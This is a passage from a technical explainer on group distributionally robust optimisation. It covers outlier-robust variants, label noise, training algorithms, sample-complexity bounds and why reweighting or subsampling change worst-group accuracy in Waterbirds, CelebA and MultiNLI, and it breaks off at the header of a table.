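With losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, setting ε to 20% removes the 10. The worst half of the remaining losses averages 3.5, compared with 6.2 for the worst half of all five. An example removed in one step can return in a later step if its loss falls.

Zhai and colleagues prove that DORO's error on clean data shrinks with ε, the share of outliers, at the best rate any method can achieve. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the error bound is proportional to ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for chi-squared. Reducing ε tenfold therefore divides the bound by 5.6 for CVaR but only by 1.8 for chi-squared, whose adversary can put very large weights on a few examples.

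The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved the worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but several gains are small relative to their margins of error. On CelebA, it also raised CVaR's average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and when to stop training. They found no satisfactory way to do this without group labels and left the problem open.

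### Telling a rare group from bad data

In the original worked example, 90% of the pooled outcomes are 0 and 10% are 1. The worst-case answer is 0.5 if the 1s come from a minority domain, but the right answer is 0 if they are recording errors. The dataset is the same either way, so no method can tell the two cases apart without more information or assumptions.

In CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. In one test, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO dropped 0.5% of examples, and lower when it dropped more. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Another possible explanation is that higher settings remove rare but correctly labelled faces, since dropping 1% is enough to remove the entire smallest group.

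Wang and colleagues argue that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from minority groups have consistently high ones, which could help tell them apart. Their method, which trains ensembles on the highest losses in each batch, still beat random upweighting after they corrupted 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. But that test measured how well the ensembles handled unfamiliar images, so it is only indirect evidence about minority groups.

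Group labels alone don't solve the problem. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares group DRO with the paper's own method, POTER, on training data with a share of the labels flipped at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
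|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 87.6 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 87.9 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 85.3 | 54.8 | 78.2 |

Mislabelled examples from a common group can outnumber the correctly labelled ones in a rare group. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong and the learner uses them to form the groups, the "waterbird on land" group will contain about 350 landbirds and roughly 50 real waterbirds. Group DRO then gives extra weight to a group in which most labels are wrong.

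*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for group DRO whose result is within a constant factor of the best possible, even if the label errors are arbitrary. However, it covers only a single neuron with squared loss.

POTER relies instead on a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It takes the rare groups from this set as a reference and matches training examples to reference examples with the same label, keeping the total distance between their image features as small as possible. An example gets a large weight if giving it more weight would reduce this distance. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the real waterbirds in the reference, so it gets little weight, however high its loss is.

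This also worked when only the rare groups had wrong labels. With 60% of those labels flipped, POTER scored 78.3% on Waterbirds, while a method that corrects labels by looking at similar examples scored 7.5%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a trusted set with group labels, and weights the other training examples by their estimated influence on performance on that set. Almost all the mislabelled minority examples got weights close to zero. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside the trusted set were wrong.

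Both methods need someone to find and correctly label examples from each rare group. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from the validation set.

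## Computing the solution and what it costs in data

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a few examples and moves θ slightly in the direction that lowers their loss. An obvious way to adapt this to the worst case is to find the domain with the highest risk and take the gradient step on it alone.

This procedure never converges in the worked example, where every outcome is 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B. Suppose θ is 0.375 and the step size is 0.2. B has the higher risk, 0.39 compared with 0.14, and a step on B moves θ to 0.625. Now A has the higher risk by the same margin, so the next step moves θ back to 0.375. θ keeps alternating between these two values, and the worst-case risk stays at 0.39 instead of the optimal 0.25.

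The gradient of a smooth average shrinks to zero as θ approaches the solution, and so do the steps. In this example, the gradient of the worst domain's risk stays close to −1 just below 0.5 and close to 1 just above it, so θ keeps jumping back and forth across 0.5. Halving the step size narrows the range of these jumps to 0.44–0.56 but also slows training. With real data, the learner also has to estimate the risks from a few examples, so a domain may look worst only because of an unlucky sample. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier group DRO algorithm that picked the worst group at each step was sometimes unstable.

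### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The standard remedy is to give every domain a weight and change the weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a domain e, with every domain equally likely, and then an example from it.
2. Multiply the domain's weight q_e by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
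4. Subtract η_θ × q_e × (gradient of the loss) from θ, where η_θ is the step size for the model.

The table shows three rounds starting from the pooled answer, θ = 0.1, with η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.2. The random draws are B, A and B.

| Round | Domain drawn | Loss | New weight on A | New weight on B | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
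| 2 | A | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | B | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

In the first round, B's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.81) = 1.12. Dividing by the new total of 1.62 gives 0.69. The gradient of B's loss is 2(0.1 − 1) = −1.8, so θ rises by 0.2 × 0.69 × 1.8 = 0.25.

After three rounds, θ is close to 0.5, but B's weight is much too high because B had high losses early on. The model will therefore overshoot, A's losses will rise, and the weights will move back towards A.

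Apart from renormalisation, a domain's weight is the exponential of η_q times the sum of the losses drawn from it so far. With η_q = 0.01, a single loss of 1 raises the weight by only about 1%, so a domain needs persistently high losses to get a large weight. The method adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training, since computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time in both.

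### Why the averages converge

We can treat training as a repeated game in which the learner picks θ_t and the adversary picks q_t in round t. In this theory, regret has a different meaning from the one in minimax regret optimisation. It is how much better a player could have done, on average per round, with the best single choice in hindsight. Write L(θ, q) for the risk Σ q_e R_e(θ). After T rounds:

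1. If the adversary's regret is a, the average of L(θ_t, q) over the rounds is at most the average of L(θ_t, q_t) plus a, for every fixed q.
2. If the learner's regret is b, the average of L(θ_t, q_t) is at most the average of L(θ, q_t) plus b, for every fixed θ. Choosing the robust model as θ makes this at most the lowest possible worst-case risk plus b.
3. If the risks are convex, the risk of the averaged model, (θ_1 + … + θ_T)/T, is at most the average of the risks of θ_1 to θ_T.

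Together, these steps show that the averaged model's worst-case risk is within a + b of the best possible. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary sees every domain's risk in each round, multiplicative weights with a suitable step size keep the adversary's regret, a, to at most √(ln m / (2T)), which is 0.017 for 243 domains and 10,000 rounds. Gradient descent also makes b small if the losses are convex and the parameters are bounded.

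The guarantee covers the average θ because the latest θ may never converge. Suppose we train on A and B with absolute error, so that the risks are θ and 1 − θ. While B's weight is above one half, θ rises. Once θ passes 0.5, B's weight starts to fall, but θ keeps rising until that weight drops below one half. Even with small steps and no sampling noise, θ and B's weight circle around the saddle point, while the average of θ approaches 0.5.

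Drawing one domain at a time makes the estimates noisier. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error of the averaged model is at most

2m √(10(D²G² + M² ln m)/T),

where D bounds the size of θ, G the size of the gradient and M the loss. Halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. If all three constants are 1, an error of at most 0.1 takes about 150,000 steps with four groups and 1.5 billion with 243 domains. These are upper limits, and training is often much faster.

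#### What is lost for neural networks

The argument fails for neural networks in two places. Gradient descent no longer guarantees low regret, because it may get stuck near a poor solution. Averaging the parameters of two networks can also produce a network that is worse than both. Choosing one of the T networks at random would fix only the second problem, because its expected risk is the average of their risks. In practice, people usually keep a network from late in training or the one with the best validation score, and the theorem gives no guarantee for either.

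Fidon and colleagues prove a weaker result for a related method that weights individual examples. If a ReLU network is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough, training reaches a point where the gradient of the robust objective is as small as desired. A small gradient doesn't guarantee that the worst-case risk is close to its minimum.

### Smoothing the maximum

Another way to stop the jumps is to reward the adversary for spreading its weights. Entropy, H(q) = −Σ q_e ln q_e, is highest when all the weights are equal. Adding it to the inner problem gives

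max over q of [Σ q_e R_e(θ) + τH(q)] = τ ln Σ exp(R_e(θ)/τ).

The right side is called a log-sum-exp. As in a KL ball, the weights that maximise the left side are q_e = exp(R_e(θ)/τ)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives ln q_e = R_e(θ)/τ − ln Z. Substituting this into the left side cancels the risks and leaves τ ln Z, which is the right side.

For m domains, the log-sum-exp is between the maximum risk and the maximum risk plus τ ln m, so it approximates the maximum closely when the temperature τ is low. Every domain now gets some weight, but the weights concentrate on the active domains as τ falls. In the earlier three-domain example, domain C's exact weight at θ = 0.5 is zero. With the log-sum-exp, its weight is 3.9% at τ = 0.1, 0.3% at τ = 0.05, and less than one part in 100 billion at τ = 0.01.

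A high temperature makes training more stable. With A and B alone, the curvature of the smoothed objective at θ = 0.5 is 2 + 1/τ. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, which jumped back and forth before, now converges if τ is above 0.125. Below that, the weights switch so quickly from one domain to the other that gradient descent jumps back and forth again.

Fidon and colleagues apply the same smoothing to individual examples. Calculating the exact weights would require every example's current loss at every step, so they store the last loss computed for each example and draw examples for each batch with probability proportional to exp(stored loss/τ). They then update the stored losses for that batch. An easy example still has a small chance of being drawn, so its stored loss can be updated if it becomes hard.

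### The dual and small batches

With a ball around one training distribution, the adversary may have a separate weight for each of a million examples. For CVaR, a standard identity replaces all these weights with a single number, η:

CVaR at level α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(0, ℓ − η)] }.

For the five losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with α at 40% and η = 3, the excess losses are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 7, which average 1.6. The formula gives 3 + 2.5 × 1.6 = 7, as before. Because the objective is now an average over examples, the learner can use ordinary stochastic gradient descent to minimise over θ and η jointly.

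This method works less well for other sets. The dual of a chi-squared ball has a second multiplier that makes the method unstable, and Namkoong and Duchi found that it failed to converge in practice. For groups, Sagawa and colleagues point out that the formula contains max(0, group risk − η), which can't be estimated without bias from a few examples. If a group's losses are equally often 0 and 2 and η is 1, the group's risk is 1 and the true value of this term is 0, but estimates from single examples average 0.5.

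#### The bias of a batch

*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler approach, which is to draw a small batch, find the worst-case weights within it, and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. The batch estimate of the worst-case risk is too low on average because a batch often misses the worst examples. For example, the worst 20% of the five losses is the single loss of 10. A batch of five draws with replacement contains no 10 about a third of the time, so its highest loss averages 7.9 rather than 10.

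For a batch of n examples, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most of order 1/√(αn) for CVaR. It falls faster, at a rate of 1/n, if the adversary is limited by a chi-squared penalty instead of a fixed radius. The number of gradient calculations needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters.

In their ImageNet experiment, they trained a linear classifier to sort photographs into 1,000 classes using features from an existing network. The table shows how much data they had to process to get within 2% of the best training objective with the chi-squared penalty.

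| Batch size | Passes over the data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 |
| 50 | 5 | 116 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 |
| Whole dataset | 180 | 380 |

Batches of 10 were slow partly because of software overhead, but in a smaller experiment on digits they never got within 2%. The bias did less harm than the theory allows. The estimated risks were too low by about the predicted amount, but the models that minimised them were close to the right ones.

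Levy and colleagues also tested a multilevel estimator that largely removes the bias. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It takes the difference between the robust gradient on the whole batch and the average of the robust gradients on its two halves, then scales that difference up to compensate for how rarely it draws a batch of that size. For CVaR, it needs on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient calculations, where ε is the allowed error, and no method can improve on this in general by more than logarithmic factors. The known guarantee for the one-number dual is on the order of 1/(α²ε²) calculations, which is 100 times as many when α is 1%. In the experiments, however, the multilevel estimator was so noisy that it converged more slowly than ordinary batches.

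### Averaging the weights

The Lagrangian algorithm that Słowik and Bottou describe averages the weights instead of the models. It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train the model on the mixture with the current weights.
2. Measure its risk in each domain, subtract any offsets, and calculate new weights in proportion to exp(β × result).
3. Average these new weights with all the earlier ones.

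Each new set of weights has less influence than the last, so the mixture gradually stops changing. In the noisy version of the worked example, B's outcomes have a variance of 0.5 and the exact worst-case weight on B is 0.75. If training fully minimises the risk on each mixture and β = 10, B's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.66, then to 0.71, and stays there. It stops short of 0.75 because exponential weights smooth the maximum. A larger β would bring it closer.

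Convex duality justifies this method, but people also use it with neural networks. Słowik and Bottou regard their stationary-point theorem as only partial support for doing so.

### Finding the mixture first

The methods so far adjust the weights and the model together. MixMax, by Thudi and Maddison, finds the weights first. It uses their theorem that a sufficiently flexible model solves group DRO by fitting the mixture with the highest Bayes error.

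The method first trains a separate predictor f_e for each domain. Under cross-entropy or squared error, the best predictor for a mixture with weights q is

f_q(x) = Σ q_e p_e(x) f_e(x) / Σ q_e p_e(x),

where p_e(x) is the probability of input x in domain e. MixMax can therefore estimate the lowest risk on any mixture without training another model. This risk is a concave function of the weights, so it has no local peaks to trap the search, and exponential updates like those above can find the maximum. In the worked example, the separate predictors are 0 and 1, the best prediction for a mixture with weight q on B is q, and its risk is q(1 − q). The maximum is at q = 0.5, as before.

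The learner can then train one new model on the chosen mixture or combine the separate predictors using the formula. The first option requires more training, while the second requires more computation for each prediction.

Thudi and Maddison tested MixMax on sequences from three random processes, using small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Its combined predictor had a lower worst-group loss than the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues and needed similar resources to train. The advantage was largest when the three processes differed most. They also tested MixMax with XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees and has no fixed list of parameters for the earlier algorithms to update. On census and celebrity-attribute data, MixMax did as well as or better than weighting the groups equally in every setting. Its clearest gains in worst-group accuracy were 1.6, 2.3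 and 3.2 percentage points.

These results come from the best settings for each method, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The biggest practical obstacle is estimating p_e(x), which is very hard for inputs such as photographs. The learner can skip this step only if all domains have the same distribution of inputs, because p_e(x) then cancels out of the formula.

### How many examples k domains require

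Researchers in multi-distribution learning study how many examples a learner needs to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-case error across k distributions. This number depends on the VC dimension d of the class of models, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that separate points on a plane, d is 3.

Learning one distribution takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Treating k distributions separately, with an equal sample from each, takes dk/ε². In *On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao showed that a learner needs far fewer examples if it chooses which distribution to sample next as it learns. For a finite list of N models, the total is of order (ln N + k)/ε², so the number of distributions adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

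Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether (d + k)/ε² examples are enough for infinite classes. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that they are, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reached almost the same bound, but its algorithm takes exponential time.

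For 243 cameras, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, drawing an equal sample from each camera would take about 97 million examples, while sampling on demand would take about 500,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their rough ratio is meaningful. In the formula, the d term accounts for the examples needed to learn one shared model, and the k term for those needed to check it on each distribution.

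#### Why sampling on demand helps

A fixed plan has to prepare for every distribution to be the hard one. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, construct a case that shows the cost. Suppose that, of 100 distributions, 89 need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000 and one needs 10,000, but nobody knows which is which. A learner can work in three rounds:

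1. Draw 100 examples from every distribution, or 10,000 in all, which is enough to learn and rule out the 89 easy ones.
2. Draw 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, or 11,000 in all.
3. Draw 10,000 from the last one.

The total is 31,000 examples. Drawing the same fixed number of examples from every distribution would take 10,000 from each, or a million in all. With only two rounds, the learner would have to skip a stage and would need at least 110,000.

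The number of rounds also matters, because waiting for each round of data can be slow. If some model makes no errors on any distribution, about ln k rounds are enough to achieve the best possible total amount of data. In the general case, the algorithm by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues takes on the order of (ln k)/ε² rounds, or about 2,200 in the example with 243 cameras. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reduce this to about √k rounds, or 16 in the example.

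#### Where the bounds change

Fewer samples are needed in total if some model is accurate on every distribution. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) proves a bound of (d + k)(ε + ν)/ε², where ν is the lowest possible worst-case error. If ν and ε are both 0.05, this is a tenth of the general bound.

The small number of examples also depends on allowing a randomised answer, such as a classifier picked at random from a list for each prediction. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that a learner who must choose a single model from the class may need dk/ε² examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, cite a result that turning the randomised answer into a fixed one is computationally hard.

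Hanashiro and colleagues study noisy labels when one classifier is the best possible on every distribution. With one distribution and a constant noise rate below one half, order d/ε examples are enough, so many researchers might have expected (d + k)/ε for k distributions. Instead, the cost is at least of order

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε),

even if the learner may use a different classifier for each distribution. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε to check a classifier, which takes about 1/ε² examples. It can avoid this check only by learning each distribution separately, at a cost of d/ε each. For the 243 cameras, the lower bound is about 117,000 examples, compared with 25,000 for the hoped-for rate.

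When each distribution's own lowest error is unknown, matching it adds another term of order k√d/ε to the number of examples needed, or about 154,000 more here. Minimising regret across domains has the same difficulty.

All these bounds assume that the learner can collect fresh examples from any distribution it chooses. Most group DRO experiments use a fixed dataset instead. An algorithm can sample the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land repeatedly, but after the first pass further draws give no new information about such birds, and a large network can memorise all 56.

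## What happens in neural networks that can fit all their training data

If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on every training example, its loss is 0.001 in every group, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and DRO. It may still do badly on new examples from a rare group if it has only memorised that group's training examples.

### The experiment on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, whose smallest groups have 56, 1,387 and 1,521 training examples. They started from pretrained networks that are small by current standards, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the sentence pairs.

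With standard settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. On CelebA, both classified about 95% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% of those in the worst group.

The researchers then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to penalise large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as usual. The other was to stop training early, after one pass over the images or three over the sentence pairs. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

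| Dataset | Method | Standard training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

A network that can't fit all its training data must make some errors, and ERM and group DRO distribute those errors differently across groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Because the penalty prevented memorisation, these training accuracies carried over fairly well to new photographs. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty, so only early stopping helped.

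The benefit of DRO looks larger than it is in the early-stopping column, because early stopping made ERM much worse on both image datasets. With the best settings for each method, the gap between the methods on Waterbirds was 28 percentage points instead of 79.

Group DRO also scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds under standard training, although both networks had perfect training accuracy. So a perfect fit doesn't always cancel the effect of the weights.

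### Adjusting for group size

Even a heavily penalised network memorises small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds experiment with group DRO and a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training risk:

min over θ of max over g of [R_g(θ) + C/√n_g],

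where R_g is the average training loss in group g, n_g is the number of examples, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the risk of the group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of the group with 3,498. If the two groups tie for the highest adjusted risk, the small group's training loss must therefore be 0.23 lower than the large group's. The same terms would have no effect in ERM, because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

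The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the smaller groups did better and the larger ones did worse.

### Why reweighting can lead to the same model

Many different networks can fit the same training data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the weights on the training losses do not affect which of these networks training finds. The result covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes group DRO, CVaR and fixed importance weights.

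The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. The inputs x_1, …, x_n must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

1. The gradient of the loss on example i is the prediction error multiplied by x_i. A step on any weighted loss therefore adds some multiple of each training input to θ.
2. After any number of steps, the total change in θ is still a weighted sum of the training inputs. In other words, it lies in their span.
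3. Only one such change fits every example exactly. If there were two, their difference would lie in the span but be at right angles to every training input, and only the zero vector has both properties.
4. If the training loss goes to zero, θ must therefore approach this one solution. The weights affect the route and the speed, but not the destination.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss goes to zero if the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small enough.

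#### A four-photograph example

A small version of Waterbirds shows what this means for a rare group. A linear model has to output 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, starting with all its parameters at zero. It has six inputs:

- The bird's shape is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird.
- The background is 3 for water and −3 for land.
- Four more inputs each represent a detail unique to one training photograph, such as an oddly shaped cloud. Each is 3 in that photograph and 0 everywhere else.

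There are four training photographs. The bird matches the background in three of them, and the fourth shows a waterbird on land.

Every reweighting that fits all four photographs ends with a parameter of 0.262 for shape and 0.098 for background. For a new waterbird on land, the prediction is 0.262 − 3 × 0.098 = −0.03, so the model classifies it as a landbird. The model correctly classifies the training photograph of a waterbird on land only because it has memorised that photograph's unique detail. A model that used only shape, with a parameter of 1, would fit all four photographs and classify every new one correctly. Gradient descent can't reach that model from zero, because it can only produce weighted sums of the training inputs, which also include some of the unique details.

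The weights do matter early in training. After one small step of ERM, the background's parameter is 1.5 times as large as the shape's, so the model relies mostly on the background. If the mismatched photograph has half the total weight instead of a quarter, the background's parameter is zero after one step, and the model classifies every new bird correctly. A very strong penalty on the parameters has almost the same effect as stopping after one step. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that strong penalties and early stopping helped DRO but harmed ERM.

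#### Wide networks

Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to very wide neural networks trained with squared error. The parameters of such a network change so little during training that a linear model approximates it closely. For networks with layers of width d, the predictions of one trained with reweighting and one trained with ERM eventually differ by at most a constant multiple of d^(−1/4). Making the networks 16 times as wide halves this bound.

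A weak penalty doesn't change the conclusion. If a wide enough network is trained with a penalty and its training risk stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. Reweighting the examples can therefore make much difference only if the penalty noticeably raises the training loss. In an experiment with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a weak one, but reached different parameters with a penalty 100 times as strong as the weak one.

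#### Classification losses

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no minimum at finite parameter values when the model can fit all the data, so the parameters keep growing during training. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that the parameters grow in the same direction however the training examples are weighted, as long as each weight settles at a positive value. This is the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

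Late in training, an example's loss is about exp(−m), where m is how far the model's score is on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect as reducing m by 4.6, since 100 × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 4.6)). This shift becomes negligible as the scores grow without limit.

However, the shift can take a very long time to fade. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained only the final, linear layer of several networks, and the parameters had not reached the max-margin direction even after ten times the usual number of steps. Slow convergence may also explain why group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds when both had perfect training accuracy.

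The proof for wide networks fails here because a linear model does not approximate a network whose parameters grow without limit. A penalty keeps the parameters finite, and Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case. If the training loss is very low, the network gives the same answer as a fixed max-margin classifier on every input far enough from that classifier's boundary.

#### What the theorem leaves open

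The theorem assumes long training without early stopping, and networks so wide that their internal features hardly change. Real networks learn new features during training, and the weights on the training examples could affect which features they learn. The wide-network results also don't cover networks with ReLU units, which most image networks use.

The theorem also suggests that more training examples or a different starting point, such as better pretraining, might work better than new weights, because they can change the solution that training converges to. A loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m^α, can also change it. Multiplying this loss by w is equivalent to dividing m by w^(1/α), and a proportional change doesn't fade as m grows.

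### Balancing the groups instead

If group DRO's gains come mostly from regularisation and group labels, a simpler method might match it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two such methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Group reweighting samples every group equally often. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains with ERM.

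For each method and dataset, 50 random combinations of settings were run five times each, and the best was chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent and the share of the training data left after subsampling.

| Dataset | Data kept | ERM | Group reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
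| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |

On the first three datasets, the methods that use group labels did about equally well. Subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. One pass over the subsampled data took about 5 minutes instead of 39. ERM did far better on CelebA than the 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, which shows how much these comparisons depend on tuning.

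MultiNLI is the exception, and Sagawa and colleagues had also found a large advantage for group DRO there. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading clue is too weak to justify full balancing. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs have a negation in the second sentence, so a network must use other features to do well. Subsampling discards 96% of the data it could learn those features from. Group DRO can instead give the rare groups only as much weight as necessary.

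#### Subsampling and reweighting are not equivalent

Reweighting and subsampling both make the groups count equally, but subsampling also changes which examples the network has to fit. In the four-photograph example, if we keep only the mismatched photograph and one of the others, training to a perfect fit gives shape a parameter of 0.18 and the background a parameter of zero. The model then classifies every new bird correctly, which reweighting the original four photographs could not achieve.

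Idrissi and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. When they allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues) offers an explanation based on the tails of the data distribution. A max-margin boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. A large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one, so it can push the boundary towards the small group. Subsampling the large group removes this imbalance.

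Group labels matter even more for choosing the settings than for training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Both drops are more than twice the 7-point gap between the two methods.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained with ERM scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test photographs but 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any mismatched photographs, scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two tests.

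The fault therefore seemed to lie mainly in the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Take a small labelled set that the network has not trained on, and subsample it so that every group is the same size.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on this set, keeping all the other layers fixed.

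The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, using published figures for group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |

DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but it trains on those examples, whereas group DRO uses them only to choose settings. DFR can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In one artificial dataset, each image had an easy-to-learn digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the answer in training, a new last layer could not fully recover the information about the vehicle.

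Later work showed that balanced data is the important part of last-layer retraining. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reported that retraining with equal numbers of examples from each class, but no group labels, reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without class balancing.

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance between groups, making the minority groups between 5% and 100% as large as the majority groups. They set this ratio separately for the original training data and the retraining data, and kept the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which is further evidence that equal weights are the wrong choice for that dataset.

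These 2025 experiments used the same two networks as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also used them, and describes group DRO with early stopping as the most competitive version of the method. Neither study shows whether balancing and group DRO still perform so similarly in much larger networks.

### Very small groups

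In most of these tests, the rare groups had hundreds or thousands of examples. Delzer and Bender tested a harder case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained small image networks from scratch on 800 images, with only eight in each rare group, and most of the networks fitted all 800. They then tried to correct each network with several methods, including group DRO with a strong penalty. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on three of the datasets.

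| Task | Misleading clue | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
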